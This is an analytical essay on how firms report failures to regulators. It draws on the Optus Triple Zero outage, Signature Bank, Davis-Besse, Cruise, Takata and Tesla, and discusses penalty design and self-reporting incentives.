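The Australian telephone company Optus sent its first notice within an hour of declaring a major incident, but the notice was badly misleading. Early on 18 September 2025, Optus's contractor Nokia began a firewall upgrade at an exchange in South Australia without first diverting emergency calls. Ordinary calls still connected, but many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed.

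Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* summarises the timeline that Optus gave a Senate inquiry. The first emergency call failed at 12:18 am. Within about half an hour, engineers had opened tickets about failed calls, though their data did not identify these as emergency calls. From 10:13 am, at least five customers told an Optus call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero. The South Australian ambulance service rang at 1:15 pm, and Optus declared a major incident at 1:51 pm. A reporting deadline measured from when Optus became aware of the failure could have started at several of these points, depending on whose awareness counted.

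Optus fixed the fault by 2:34 pm and phoned the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecommunications regulator, at about the same time. It then sent the communications department two emails, published as Optus' *Issue with calls to Triple Zero in SA and WA* (2025). At 2:45 pm, Optus wrote that some customers were having trouble with emergency calls. At 2:52 pm, it wrote that services were back to normal and that "10 calls may have been impacted".

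Both emails went to an old address. The department had changed its address for outage notices only seven days earlier, though it had warned companies weeks before, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. A senator asked why the old mailbox had not sent an automatic reply. Optus had copied in the minister's office, so the government still had some notice, but nobody corrected the address until the following Monday.

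The number did more damage than the address. At first, Optus could not detect the failed emergency calls. Nokia's data showed none, because the calls had not reached the part of the network that normally records them. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, saw nothing unusual either. Optus engineers had to devise another way to find the calls. By 7:50 pm they had identified 100 affected customers, and late that night they found another 524.

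Optus was then slow to disclose what it knew. Its chief executive, Stephen Rue, learned on Friday morning that people had died, but did not phone the ACMA's chair until 2:36 pm, almost 19 hours after his engineers had reached the figure of 100. At 3:29 pm the ACMA told the department that the outage had affected more than 600 calls, according to a chronology in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-090*. iTnews' *ACMA altering outage data handling as public register nears* (2025) reports that Rue told the inquiry he had thought it best "to get the information accurately together" before informing officials. That aim might justify taking time over a final report, but it is a poor reason to delay correcting a figure that the regulator is relying on and that people inside the company know is far too low.

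The official counts kept changing. On 22 September Optus found seven more calls, which brought the total to 631. Two days later Rue said that only 480 of those callers had failed to get through, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187*. An independent review later put the number at 455 failed calls out of 605, reports James in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*. By that count, the first figure was about 45 times too low, and the figure of more than 600 was too high if officials took it to mean calls that never connected. Optus had also undercounted after a nationwide outage in 2023, when it first reported 228 failed emergency calls from mobiles and raised this to about 2,700 eleven weeks later, according to Critical Comms' *Optus admits 2700 Triple Zero calls failed during outage* (2024).

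In July 2026 the ACMA (2026) took Optus to court, alleging a total of 1,005 breaches of two obligations. This total is not another estimate of failed calls.

The ACMA had already written stricter reporting rules in response to the 2023 outage, but they took effect on 1 November 2025, six weeks after this outage. When an outage affects emergency calls, carriers must now share its scale, cause, location and expected duration with emergency services and government bodies. The ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, which lists an address for each recipient, explains that carriers need only provide what they know at the time and must add the cause to their next update once they know it. A written report is due within 45 days, according to AAP's *Is it down?*. Optus began monitoring emergency calls around the clock and told its call centres to escalate every report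 of a failed emergency call. After a later failure, the company said it had responded immediately, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026).

The rules may still not fit a failure like that of September 2025. Under a separate standard, carriers must update customers and officials every six hours during the first day of a major outage, but only until it ends. Optus's outage had ended before the company counted the failed calls. An outage counts as major only if it affects more than 100,000 services, or every service in a state or territory, for over an hour. Senator Sarah Henderson suggested to the ACMA that a failure of emergency calls alone might not qualify, and its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, promised to look into it. A better rule would be based on the number of failed emergency calls and would require corrections until the company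 had accounted for all of them.

### Do short deadlines slow the repair?

Five months before the outage, Optus objected to sharing information in real time. It called this "a huge burden" on staff trying to fix the network and argued that the facts change constantly during an outage, according to The Guardian's *Months before triple zero failure, Optus claimed that giving live updates* (2025). The Financial Stability Board has raised the same concern about cyber incidents.

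Optus's notices give this objection little support. Each was a few sentences long, and a member of the government affairs team wrote them. The repair was finished before Optus sent the first one. American bank regulators estimated that a notice under the 36-hour rule would take up to three hours of staff time, including internal discussions. Listing the failed calls did require engineers, but Optus needed the list anyway to check on the callers. It learned of the first death during one of those checks.

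The objection is stronger when a regulator wants detailed explanations within days, or when several authorities want the same facts on different forms. Rogers's correspondence with the CRTC shows that, a month after the outage began, the company asked for an extra week to answer a second set of questions. Regulators can reduce the work by sharing reports. The ACMA lets carriers use the same information to satisfy both of its outage rules, and CIRCIA would exempt some companies that had already reported to another federal agency.

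Short notices can also burden the regulator. During consultation on CIRCIA, critics warned that CISA would receive a flood of low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026). The ACMA already had this problem. O'Loughlin told the Senate inquiry that carriers sent large amounts of information every day, some of it about small outages that affected nobody, and that her staff were looking for ways to spot "red flags" without reading through every email. A notice about ten calls and a fault that Optus had already fixed would have been easy to overlook.

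## How regulators treat partial, late and false reports

A regulator that reads an emergency report closely will nearly always find something missing or wrong. Usually it just asks again, but sometimes it fines the firm, and occasionally it closes the firm or refers the case to prosecutors. The response depends more on whether the firm admitted that something was missing, whether it could have supplied it, and whether officials made a decision believing the report was complete than on how much was missing.

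### Five kinds of deficient report

An openly flagged unknown is a question that the firm says it has not answered, with a reason. Regulators expect these in the first days, and some orders, such as NHTSA's 2014 order to GM, ask for them.

An honest error is a figure that the firm believed when it filed and corrected after learning it was wrong. Some firms in the CFTC's 2008 survey refiled their data in this way.

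A late report contains what the regulator asked for but misses the deadline. Lateness is the easiest deficiency to prove, because the regulator only needs the deadline and the date the report arrived.

In a silent omission, the firm leaves out something it knows and gives no sign that anything is missing, though every sentence in the report may be true.

A false statement is one that the person making it knows to be untrue. BP, for example, admitted misleading Congress about how much oil was flowing from its well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

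A report can move from one category to another even if its wording stays the same. Optus's first figure of ten emergency calls was probably an honest error, but it became a silent omission once engineers found many more and nobody corrected it. An omission can also become a false statement if the regulator asked for the missing fact, or if an officer swore that the answer was complete.

### The usual steps of escalation

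Regulators generally start with a letter that lists what is missing and sets a new deadline. If the second answer is vague, they ask for specifics, such as a count for each day or the name of the person who checked a figure. They may then send staff to inspect the records and equipment. The NRC can do this quickly because it keeps inspectors permanently at reactors. A regulator without the necessary expertise can bring in an outside expert, as the CRTC did with Xona Partners after the Rogers outage.

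If the firm still refuses, an American agency can go to court, which is slow, or let daily fines build up where the law provides for them. The most drastic step is to restrict what the firm may do, by suspending a permit or closing a bank. A regulator can do this to protect the public without showing that anyone lied.

Bank supervisors have a more formal process for escalating concerns. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks, and its Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) describes the steps it can take. Examiners first make a recommendation, which they address to the bank's board if the problem is serious. The FDIC can then ask the board to pass a resolution or sign a memorandum promising to fix the problem. Beyond that, it can issue a cease-and-desist order, impose fines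 or end the bank's deposit insurance.

Each of these steps gives the firm time to improve, so a regulator that escalates slowly may act too late. In July 2020 examiners told the board of Signature Bank, a large New York bank, to prepare a better plan for raising cash in an emergency. That demand was still unresolved when the bank failed in March 2023, and the bank was under no enforcement action. The FDIC (2023) concluded that it could have acted sooner and more forcefully.

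### Signature Bank, March 2023

On Friday 10 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $18.6 billion from Signature Bank, a fifth of its deposits, within hours. Silicon Valley Bank had failed that day, and depositors feared that Signature would be next. Signature survived the night with an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which also kept the Fed's payment system open late. About 1,000 payments were left to process on Monday.

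The bank's two supervisors, the FDIC and the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), had the weekend to decide whether it could reopen. They needed to know how much money customers were waiting to withdraw and how much cash the bank could raise by Monday morning. *Statement of Adrienne A. Harris* (Harris, 2023), the DFS head's testimony to the Senate, describes what happened when they asked for these figures.

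On Saturday afternoon, Signature's executives would not commit to a time for providing the data, so the regulators set a deadline of 4:00 pm. The first figures arrived at 4:44 pm and were incomplete. The bank estimated its outstanding withdrawals at $3 billion at noon on Saturday, about $2 billion that evening and $4 billion on Sunday morning. By late Sunday, the estimate was between $7.4 billion and $7.9 billion.

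The bank's figures for available cash also changed. Executives insisted that the bank could borrow against $5 billion in securities that it had not yet pledged to any lender. The regulators asked repeatedly for details. On a call at 10:00 pm on Saturday, the executives cut the figure to $900 million without explaining why. Between noon and 3:09 pm on Sunday, the bank sent four different plans for the coming week. It added a disclaimer to the last three that regulators should not rely on them for any decision.

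The regulators could check some of the bank's claims with other parties. Signature expected $5 billion in new deposits from a virtual currency company that the DFS also supervised. The DFS asked the company, which said it was moving about half that amount and the money would not arrive before Tuesday. Signature also counted on borrowing against its commercial property loans by Monday, but the New York Fed said it would need weeks to assess them. According to the bankregblog post *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*, the New York Fed repeatedly told the other regulators that it did not trust the bank's numbers.

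In February, FDIC examiners had already questioned how Signature reported its pledged securities, and the bank had to refile its year-end accounts with a correction of several billion dollars. According to the FDIC, management kept understating pledged securities in other reports until the day the bank failed, even though examiners had pointed out the mistake.

The DFS closed Signature at about 5:30 pm on Sunday. Two days later, a DFS spokesperson said the bank had "failed to provide reliable and consistent data", creating a crisis of confidence in its leaders, as American Banker's *Signature Bank was seized after leaders caused 'crisis of confidence'* reported. Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature's board, did not accept this. He said the decision had surprised him and suspected it had to do with the bank's cryptocurrency customers, according to The Real Deal's *Shaky data, crisis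 of confidence led to Signature's downfall* (2023).

The figures do little to support Frank's suspicion. By Harris's account, Signature had $4.27 billion that it could be certain of on Monday morning, at least $3 billion less than the withdrawals it already knew about. The FDIC's best case was $3 billion in cash. The bank would probably have had to close even if it had reported perfectly, and Harris herself doubted that a stronger cash position would have saved it. But by reporting bad data, the bank lost whatever chance it had of persuading the regulators to let it stay open.

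It is less clear how much of this was dishonesty. An FDIC memorandum from that Saturday called the bank's information systems "wholly inadequate", so its executives may not have known the true figures. But they knew that the New York Fed had refused one large group of loans as collateral, and they kept including those loans in their calculations. The DFS did not need to settle whether anyone had lied before acting, because a bank that cannot work out how much cash it will have on Monday cannot safely promise to pay its depositors that day. The DFS has since considered requiring banks to practise producing accurate figures quickly under stress.

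### Davis-Besse, 2001 and 2002

Signature's regulators found the problems with its figures within hours, whereas the NRC relied for months on false answers about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio.

In a reactor of this type, control rods pass through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can leak through a cracked nozzle and corrode the steel around it. In 2001 several plants found cracks running around their nozzles. Such a crack could eventually break a nozzle off, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

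In August 2001 the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this type. The operators had to explain how susceptible their plants were to cracking, what they had done to detect it and when they would next inspect the nozzles. An operator that did not plan to inspect by 31 December had to justify running the reactor past that date.

FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. Its staff estimated that a shutdown in January would last 45 days instead of 34, and that the company would spend more on replacement electricity. Over three months, employees sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant could safely wait.

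The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company sets out what was false in the letters. In one, employees wrote that they had inspected the entire lid in 1996. The engineer who had filmed that inspection reviewed and approved the letter, although his video showed that he could not see the whole lid through the small inspection openings. In another, employees described a cleaning in 2000 that would allow a good inspection in 2002, although the engineer who had inspected the lid in 2000 knew that substantial deposits of boric acid were still on it. The company also sent a calculation showing that the risk of damage to the reactor core was acceptably low. Its author had assumed that the 1996 inspection was as thorough as the letters claimed, and the engineer had assured him that it was. The calculation therefore looked like independent evidence but relied on the same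 false claim.

NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant down but did not issue it. The NRC (2003) explained that the order became unnecessary once FirstEnergy agreed to stop by 16 February 2002. About three weeks after the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, where leaking coolant had corroded the steel. The false statements came to light through this inspection of the metal, not through a closer reading of the letters.

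The NRC also missed the damage. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the review was not balanced. Either way, the agency had staff at the plant who could have checked the letters against the lid or the 1996 video.

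Punishment took years. In April 2005 the NRC proposed what was then its largest fine, as announced in *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). Of this, $5 million was for running the plant with a leak, and $450,000 was for other violations, including the incomplete and inaccurate information. The NRC also barred one engineer from nuclear work for five years.

The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) describes a much larger settlement, a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a criminal case as long as the company keeps to certain terms. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The department said the $28 million reflected the revenue the company gained by delaying the inspection. According to the Justice Department, a jury convicted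 a former manager, David Geisen, in October 2007 of making false statements and concealing information.

FirstEnergy's disclosures remained a concern. In February 2007 the NRC learned, only because it had inspectors at the plant, that the company had commissioned a new study for a dispute with its insurer. The consultants concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than FirstEnergy's earlier reports had suggested. That finding could affect how often other plants need to inspect.

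### Cruise, October 2023

The Davis-Besse letters contained plainly untrue statements. Regulators also acted against Cruise, GM's self-driving car subsidiary, for leaving a fact out of its report.

Cruise had to report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has been in use since 2021 and also covers certain driver assistance systems. At the time, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA wanted the reports to spot defects in a new technology without waiting for complaints to accumulate.

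On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle's sensors did not detect her underneath. The vehicle then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out what Cruise told NHTSA after the crash. The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call but left out the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed its one-day report, which also left out the dragging, although the form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. Later that day, Cruise gave NHTSA the full video, but it did not correct the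 written report and left the dragging out of the ten-day report as well.

NHTSA therefore had the missing fact almost at once. The Justice Department still treated the written report as a false record intended to influence the investigation, although Cruise could have argued that it had hidden nothing because the video showed the dragging. An official who reads a clear narrative may have no reason to check it against a video, particularly when many companies are filing reports. A company that leaves the most important fact out of its answer has failed to answer the question, even if it hands over the evidence separately.

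California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, acted first. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise then paused all its operations. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). In November the company agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The fines were small for a subsidiary of GM. Losing the permits did far more damage because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in its main city.

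### General Motors and Takata: fines by the day

Nine years earlier, NHTSA had imposed a daily fine on GM itself, even though the company had deceived nobody. GM had said openly that some answers would have to wait for the Valukas investigation, but NHTSA believed that it could have answered and had chosen to wait. Disclosing a gap therefore protects a firm only if it has a good reason for the gap.

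NHTSA used the same penalty against Takata, a Japanese company whose airbag inflators could explode and spray metal at people in the car. The agency sent Takata two special orders in late 2014. It began fining the company $14,000 a day, or $7,000 for each order, on 20 February 2015. Takata had handed over about 2.4 million pages of documents, but NHTSA said the company had not explained what was in them. Takata denied that it was failing to cooperate.

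A regulator can learn very little from millions of unexplained pages in the middle of an emergency. Even if the pages contain every fact the order asked for, the agency still has to find those facts and work out what they mean. This is one reason NHTSA's information requests now require a company to number its answers, arrange its documents to match the questions, and explain any document that is not clear by itself.

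In May 2015 Takata agreed to declare the inflators in about 34 million vehicles defective, and NHTSA suspended the $14,000-a-day fine, which had reached roughly $1.2 million. It is hard to tell how much the fine contributed to Takata's decision, since the company also faced lawsuits, angry car makers and hearings in Congress.

The daily fine also addressed only the deficiency NHTSA knew about. In November 2015 the agency imposed a penalty of $70 million, with more to follow if Takata broke the terms. By then it had concluded that Takata had been giving it selective, incomplete or inaccurate data since at least 2006. A daily fine can push a company to supply information the regulator knows is missing, but it gives the company no reason to correct information the regulator already believes.

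### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla concerns crash reports that the company submitted months after the crashes. The agency opened it on 19 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The versions of the Standing General Order in force when most of the crashes happened required Tesla to report a crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others one after another. When it opened the inquiry, NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which the company said it had since fixed.

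If Tesla is right, the delays arose largely because it didn't detect incidents promptly. The deadline ran from when the company had notice of an incident, so it could have reported one months after it happened without breaking the rule. Whether Tesla complied depends on what information its staff and computers had, and when.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 10 October, lists more than 100 late reports by number. For each one, Tesla had to give the date on which it first received notice and explain the delay. Where it had named an "internal data process review" as its source, it also had to say what employees did to discover the crash and when the first of them heard about it. NHTSA also asked for a chronology of every computer outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, with the reports each one had delayed. Having to match each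 report to a particular outage would make it hard for Tesla to blame all the delays on a general fault.

The letter also shows how a regulator can look for missing reports. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported a fatal crash that the agency had read about in a newspaper, and whether the company had finished searching its older data. It also told Tesla to identify any data source for which its reporting might still be incomplete, so the company had to either disclose possible gaps or deny that there were any.

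Such questions may not reveal crashes that Tesla's automatic system never detected. Senator Markey's office has pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have alerted the company. The worst crashes are then the most likely to be missing, and a regulator needs police reports, lawsuits or news coverage to find them.

Tesla's answer was due on 21 November 2025. To get more time, Tesla had to ask at least five business days beforehand, and even with an extension it had to file whatever information it had by the original date. It also had to give a reason for anything it could not answer. An incomplete, inaccurate or late answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The daily rate was about four times the one GM faced in 2014. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a penalty or closed the inquiry.

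### What regulators tolerate and what they punish

| Case | What was wrong | How it came out | How long it lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature Bank | Cash and withdrawal figures kept changing; pledged securities understated | Examiners' questions; checks with the New York Fed and a depositor | Hours for most figures; at least several weeks for pledged securities | Closure |
| Davis-Besse | False accounts of past inspections and cleaning | Workers inspected the reactor lid | About six months | $5.45 million proposed fine; $28 million settlement; criminal charges against individuals |
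| Cruise | Report left out the dragging | Cruise gave NHTSA the video | Less than a day for NHTSA; still uncorrected in the ten-day report | Permits suspended; fines of $1.5 million and $500,000 |
| General Motors | Questions left open | GM said so | 63 days of fines | $441,000 |
| Takata | Documents without explanations; selective or inaccurate data | NHTSA's investigation | About nine years for the data | $14,000 a day, then $70 million |
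| Tesla | Crash reports months late | NHTSA compared crash dates with report dates | Several months or more | Inquiry apparently still open |

The table includes only omissions that somebody eventually noticed, so the true average is probably longer. The omissions that ended quickly did so because a regulator had a second source, such as a video or another company's records. At Davis-Besse, the best source was the reactor lid, which nobody could examine until the plant shut down.

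The severity of the punishment had little to do with how long the information was missing. Cruise's omission lasted less than a day in practice and led to a criminal charge, while Tesla's delays of several months have so far led only to questions. Intent explains much of the difference. Prosecutors in the Davis-Besse and Cruise cases had evidence that employees knew the missing facts when they wrote to the regulator. If Tesla's data system did fail, its staff may not have known about the crashes.

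It also matters whether officials relied on the report. The NRC relied on FirstEnergy's letters when it let Davis-Besse run for six weeks past the agency's deadline. Luis Reyes, a senior NRC official, said that the agency would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the leak. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC generally takes no action over an honest error if the company promptly finds and corrects it before the agency has relied on the inaccurate information or asked about it. A company loses most of that protection if it waits for the NRC to notice the error.

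Regulators find it harder to punish an omission when their question was vague. Cruise's report was deficient because the order specifically required a description of what happened after the crash. If NHTSA had asked only for "a description of the crash", Cruise's lawyers could have argued that the dragging was a separate event. Similarly, the NRC used its bulletin to ask operators about their past inspections, so the false answers were central to the inquiry.

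### Does harsh treatment teach firms to say less?

After these cases, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to say as little as possible. An engineer who offers a guess on the first day may later have to explain to prosecutors why it was wrong. The company may decide to send everything through its lawyers, refuse to estimate, or answer only the literal question. If many firms do this, the regulator will get reports with fewer errors, but they will contain less information and arrive later.

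A firm can also protect itself by disclaiming its whole plan, as Signature did when it told regulators not to rely on its plans at all. This let the bank avoid vouching for any particular figure, but officials had to treat every number as doubtful. Flagging specific unknowns would have been much more useful. If the bank had said that it was sure of $900 million in securities but unsure about its property loans, officials could have used the securities figure and checked the loans.

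Regulators answer this objection partly by treating incomplete reports differently from dishonest ones. NHTSA demanded a partial response from Tesla by the original deadline, so Tesla could answer "we don't know yet" to some questions. The NRC's policy is more lenient towards unsworn oral statements than written ones, which gives plant staff some room to be wrong on the telephone. Saying less can also get a firm into trouble, as it did when prosecutors charged Cruise for disclosing less than it knew.

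Authorities also give credit for cooperation. In settling with Cruise, the Justice Department took into account that the company had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings, shared some legally privileged documents and made witnesses available. FirstEnergy received similar credit. But Cruise offered its cooperation after learning that the government was investigating. Such credit encourages companies to be frank once they are in trouble, but does less to help officials who need the facts in the first hours of a failure.

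None of these cases shows how other firms changed their behaviour afterwards, so they don't fully answer the objection. It is probably strongest for early estimates and informal calls, where an honest person can easily be wrong, and it is weak for written answers about something the company already knows. Cruise already knew that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the engineer at Davis-Besse had his own video of the lid.

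## Penalties and incentives for early and full reports

A firm that knows about a problem can tell the regulator, or stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. Its choice depends on how likely discovery is and how much more it would pay if caught than if it reported the problem.

### The firm's choice

Suppose a firm knows about an event that the regulator has not heard of. Reporting it costs the firm an amount r, which includes fines for the event, lawsuits and lost business. If the firm stays silent, the regulator discovers the event anyway with probability p, and the firm then pays s. Silence therefore costs p·s on average, and a firm that cares only about average costs reports when

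r ≤ p·s

If p is 0.2 and reporting costs $5 million, s must be at least $25 million. The penalty for silence can be smaller than s, because a firm that stays silent and is caught usually faces the same lawsuits and lost business as one that reports. If those costs and the fine for the event also total $5 million, the penalty for silence must be at least $20 million.

Doubling p to 0.4 halves the required s to $12.5 million. The penalty for silence falls by more than half, from $20 million to $7.5 million, because the firm would still lose the same $5 million on discovery. A regulator that cannot persuade the legislature to raise its maximum fine may therefore get a similar effect from more inspections or a safe way for employees to speak up.

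A cap on fines also limits which events firms will report. If the chance of detection p is 0.2 and the fine s cannot exceed $35 million, the firm reports only events that would cost it $7 million or less to report. It hides the more expensive events, which are often the ones the regulator most needs to know about.

A special order makes it riskier for a firm to hide information, because the regulator can see when a direct question goes unanswered, and a false answer adds penalties for lying. But the firm still weighs disclosing each fact against hiding it. It may admit that a system failed but leave out how long the failure lasted if it thinks nobody can check.

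### Why a regulator might charge less for reported violations

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can offer a lower fine to people who report themselves without encouraging more violations. In their model, each person can commit a harmful act, and the gain from it varies from person to person. The authority examines each person with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a fine of s. People therefore commit the act if their gain is at least the expected fine, p·s.

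Now suppose the authority offers a fine of r to anyone who confesses, and sets r equal to p·s, the amount an offender would pay on average by staying silent. The same people commit the act as before, so deterrence does not change, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. It can set r slightly below p·s to give offenders a definite reason to confess.

A hypothetical example shows how self-reporting can reduce enforcement costs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. The regulator examines a fifth of all firms and fines each violator it catches $25 million. At $50,000 each, the 200 examinations cost $10 million. If the regulator offers a $5 million fine to violators that report themselves, all 100 come forward, and examining a fifth of the other 900 firms costs $9 million. Total fines stay the same on average, at $500 million, because 100 firms pay $5 million each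 instead of 20 firms paying $25 million each. Firms that dislike risk also gain because they know what they will pay.

The regulator has to keep examining firms that report nothing, even though they are all innocent in the model. If it stopped, p would fall to zero and violators would have no reason to report.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider acts of differing severity, since a firm might report a minor violation to hide a serious one. In their solution, the authority most often examines people who report nothing, less often examines those who report a minor act, and never examines those who report the most serious act. Suppose the fine for reporting is $5 million for a serious violation and $2 million for a minor one, and a firm that lies pays $25 million in total. The regulator then needs to examine 20% of the firms that report nothing and about 13% of those that report a minor violation.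 A firm that reports a minor violation to hide a serious one pays $2 million and faces a 13% chance of paying another $23 million. It pays about $5 million on average, the same as the fine for reporting the serious violation, so it gains nothing by lying.

These results depend on several assumptions, and the most important for emergencies is that people know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that nobody in the model has to investigate to discover a violation. In the first hours of a failure, a firm often has to investigate before it knows whether it has committed one.

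The model also lets the authority choose r, but a real regulator controls only the fine. If reporting would cost a firm $4 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and p·s is $3 million, the firm will stay silent even if the regulator waives the entire fine. Firms also have to estimate p and s reasonably well. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people fail to report because they underestimate p or s, and some because they know their own chance of being caught is unusually low.

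Other assumptions matter less. Mistakes in examinations make self-reporting more valuable, because the authority then needs more examinations to deter people and saves more when self-reporting lets it skip some. Administrative costs make it less valuable, because the authority must process a payment from every violator instead of a few. In the example with 1,000 firms, self-reporting still saves money as long as processing a payment costs less than $12,500.

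The savings in the model come from fewer examinations. In an emergency, early information is usually worth much more than that, because officials can use it to limit the harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, with a toxic spill as the example. It is a reason to set r, the fine for reporting, well below p·s, but a lower r also weakens deterrence. If p·s is $5 million and r is $1 million, a firm that gains $3 million from breaking the rule will now break it and report itself. The risk is greatest for deliberate violations, because firms do not choose to have accidents, though a low fine may still make them less careful.

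The discount should also depend on when the firm reports. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the police should offer a large discount when they have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. If the full penalty is $25 million, the right discount is $20 million when the firm has a 20% chance of being penalized without reporting, and $5 million once that chance has risen to 80%. Without such a schedule, a firm can wait to see whether a journalist or an employee exposes the problem, and then report for the same discount it would have received on the first day.

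### Penalties that discourage firms from looking

A high penalty for violations can make a firm less willing to look for them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) drew attention to this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a firm whose employees sometimes break the law.

If the firm does not monitor its employees, five of them commit an offence and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors them, only three commit an offence, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so it can expect to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring therefore prevents two offences but increases the firm's expected fines by $5 million if each fine is $10 million, or by $50 million if each is $100 million. The firm must also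 pay for the monitoring itself.

Monitoring raises the risk of detection even if the firm keeps its findings to itself, because the authorities can subpoena its records and its employees can disclose them.

Whether monitoring lowers a firm's expected fines depends on how many offences it prevents and how much it raises the probability of detection. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring reduces the offences from five to two and raises the probability of detection to one in three. The firm's expected fines then fall by a third, so it has some reason to monitor. But it saves only a third of a fine by preventing three offences, so it will probably monitor less than it should.

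Fines for failing to report can lead firms to report more of the events they know about but detect fewer events in the first place, especially if the reporting deadline is counted from when the firm becomes aware of an event.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to fine a firm more if it did not monitor, investigate and report. A firm that did all three would still pay a substantial fine, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it bears the cost of the offences that remain.

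Suppose, in the first example, that each offence does $2 million of harm and monitoring costs $1 million. A firm that monitors is fined $4 million per detected offence and expects to be fined for one and a half offences, so its total expected cost is $7 million, including monitoring. A firm that does not monitor expects to be fined for one offence, so that fine must exceed $7 million to make monitoring worthwhile.

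This approach requires the regulator or a court to decide what adequate monitoring is. Firms will monitor too little if the standard is too low and waste money if it is too high. Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty is better than relying only on fines for the offences, which may lead to no monitoring at all. They also note that a court can assess equipment, such as a tape recorder, more easily than human effort.

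That is an argument for requiring firms to keep records. An inspector can check whether a log exists much more easily than whether an engineer read it carefully. Keeping records also stops p from falling as memories fade and computers overwrite data. The regulator can penalise a firm for not keeping them without proving what they would have contained. Without that penalty, a firm that destroys its logs may be better off than one that keeps them and answers questions.

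### Fixed, per-violation, turnover and daily fines

A fixed fine is easy to predict, but it does not grow after the deadline, so a firm that is already late has no further reason to hurry. An amount that could ruin a small firm may also mean little to a large one.

A fine per violation increases with the size of the failure, but someone has to decide what counts as one violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe 600 self-reported violations that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicised in 1998. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of them because it had not notified the authorities about batteries containing acid at 229 sites. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that the EPA counted each battery separately. Per-violation fines can also discourage a thorough search, since a firm that looks harder finds more violations to pay for.

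A fine based on turnover adjusts for the size of the firm. Under EU competition law, the European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for an incorrect answer. To force a company to answer an order, it can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, these limits are €100 million and about €1.4 million a day. But turnover is a poor guide to the harm a firm can do, and a young company with rich investors and few sales would pay very little.

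A daily fine suits an overdue report because the regulator knows it is missing and the cost rises with the delay. U.S. Code's *Penalty for failure to make reports* (2024), which is section 164 of Title 12, sets three levels of daily fine for national banks that do not properly answer the Comptroller of the Currency:

| What the bank did | Maximum fine per day |
|---|---|
| Filed a false report or missed a deadline through an inadvertent error, despite having reasonable procedures; or inadvertently filed slightly late | $2,000 |
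| Failed to file on time, or filed a false or misleading report, in any other way | $20,000 |
| Filed a false or misleading report knowingly or recklessly | $1 million or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less |

Before 1989 the fine for a missing report was $100 a day. The table shows the statutory amounts, and agencies raise such fines for inflation. My Compliance Resource's *Board's Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* lists similar penalty tiers for banks under the Federal Reserve, with amounts nearly twice as high.

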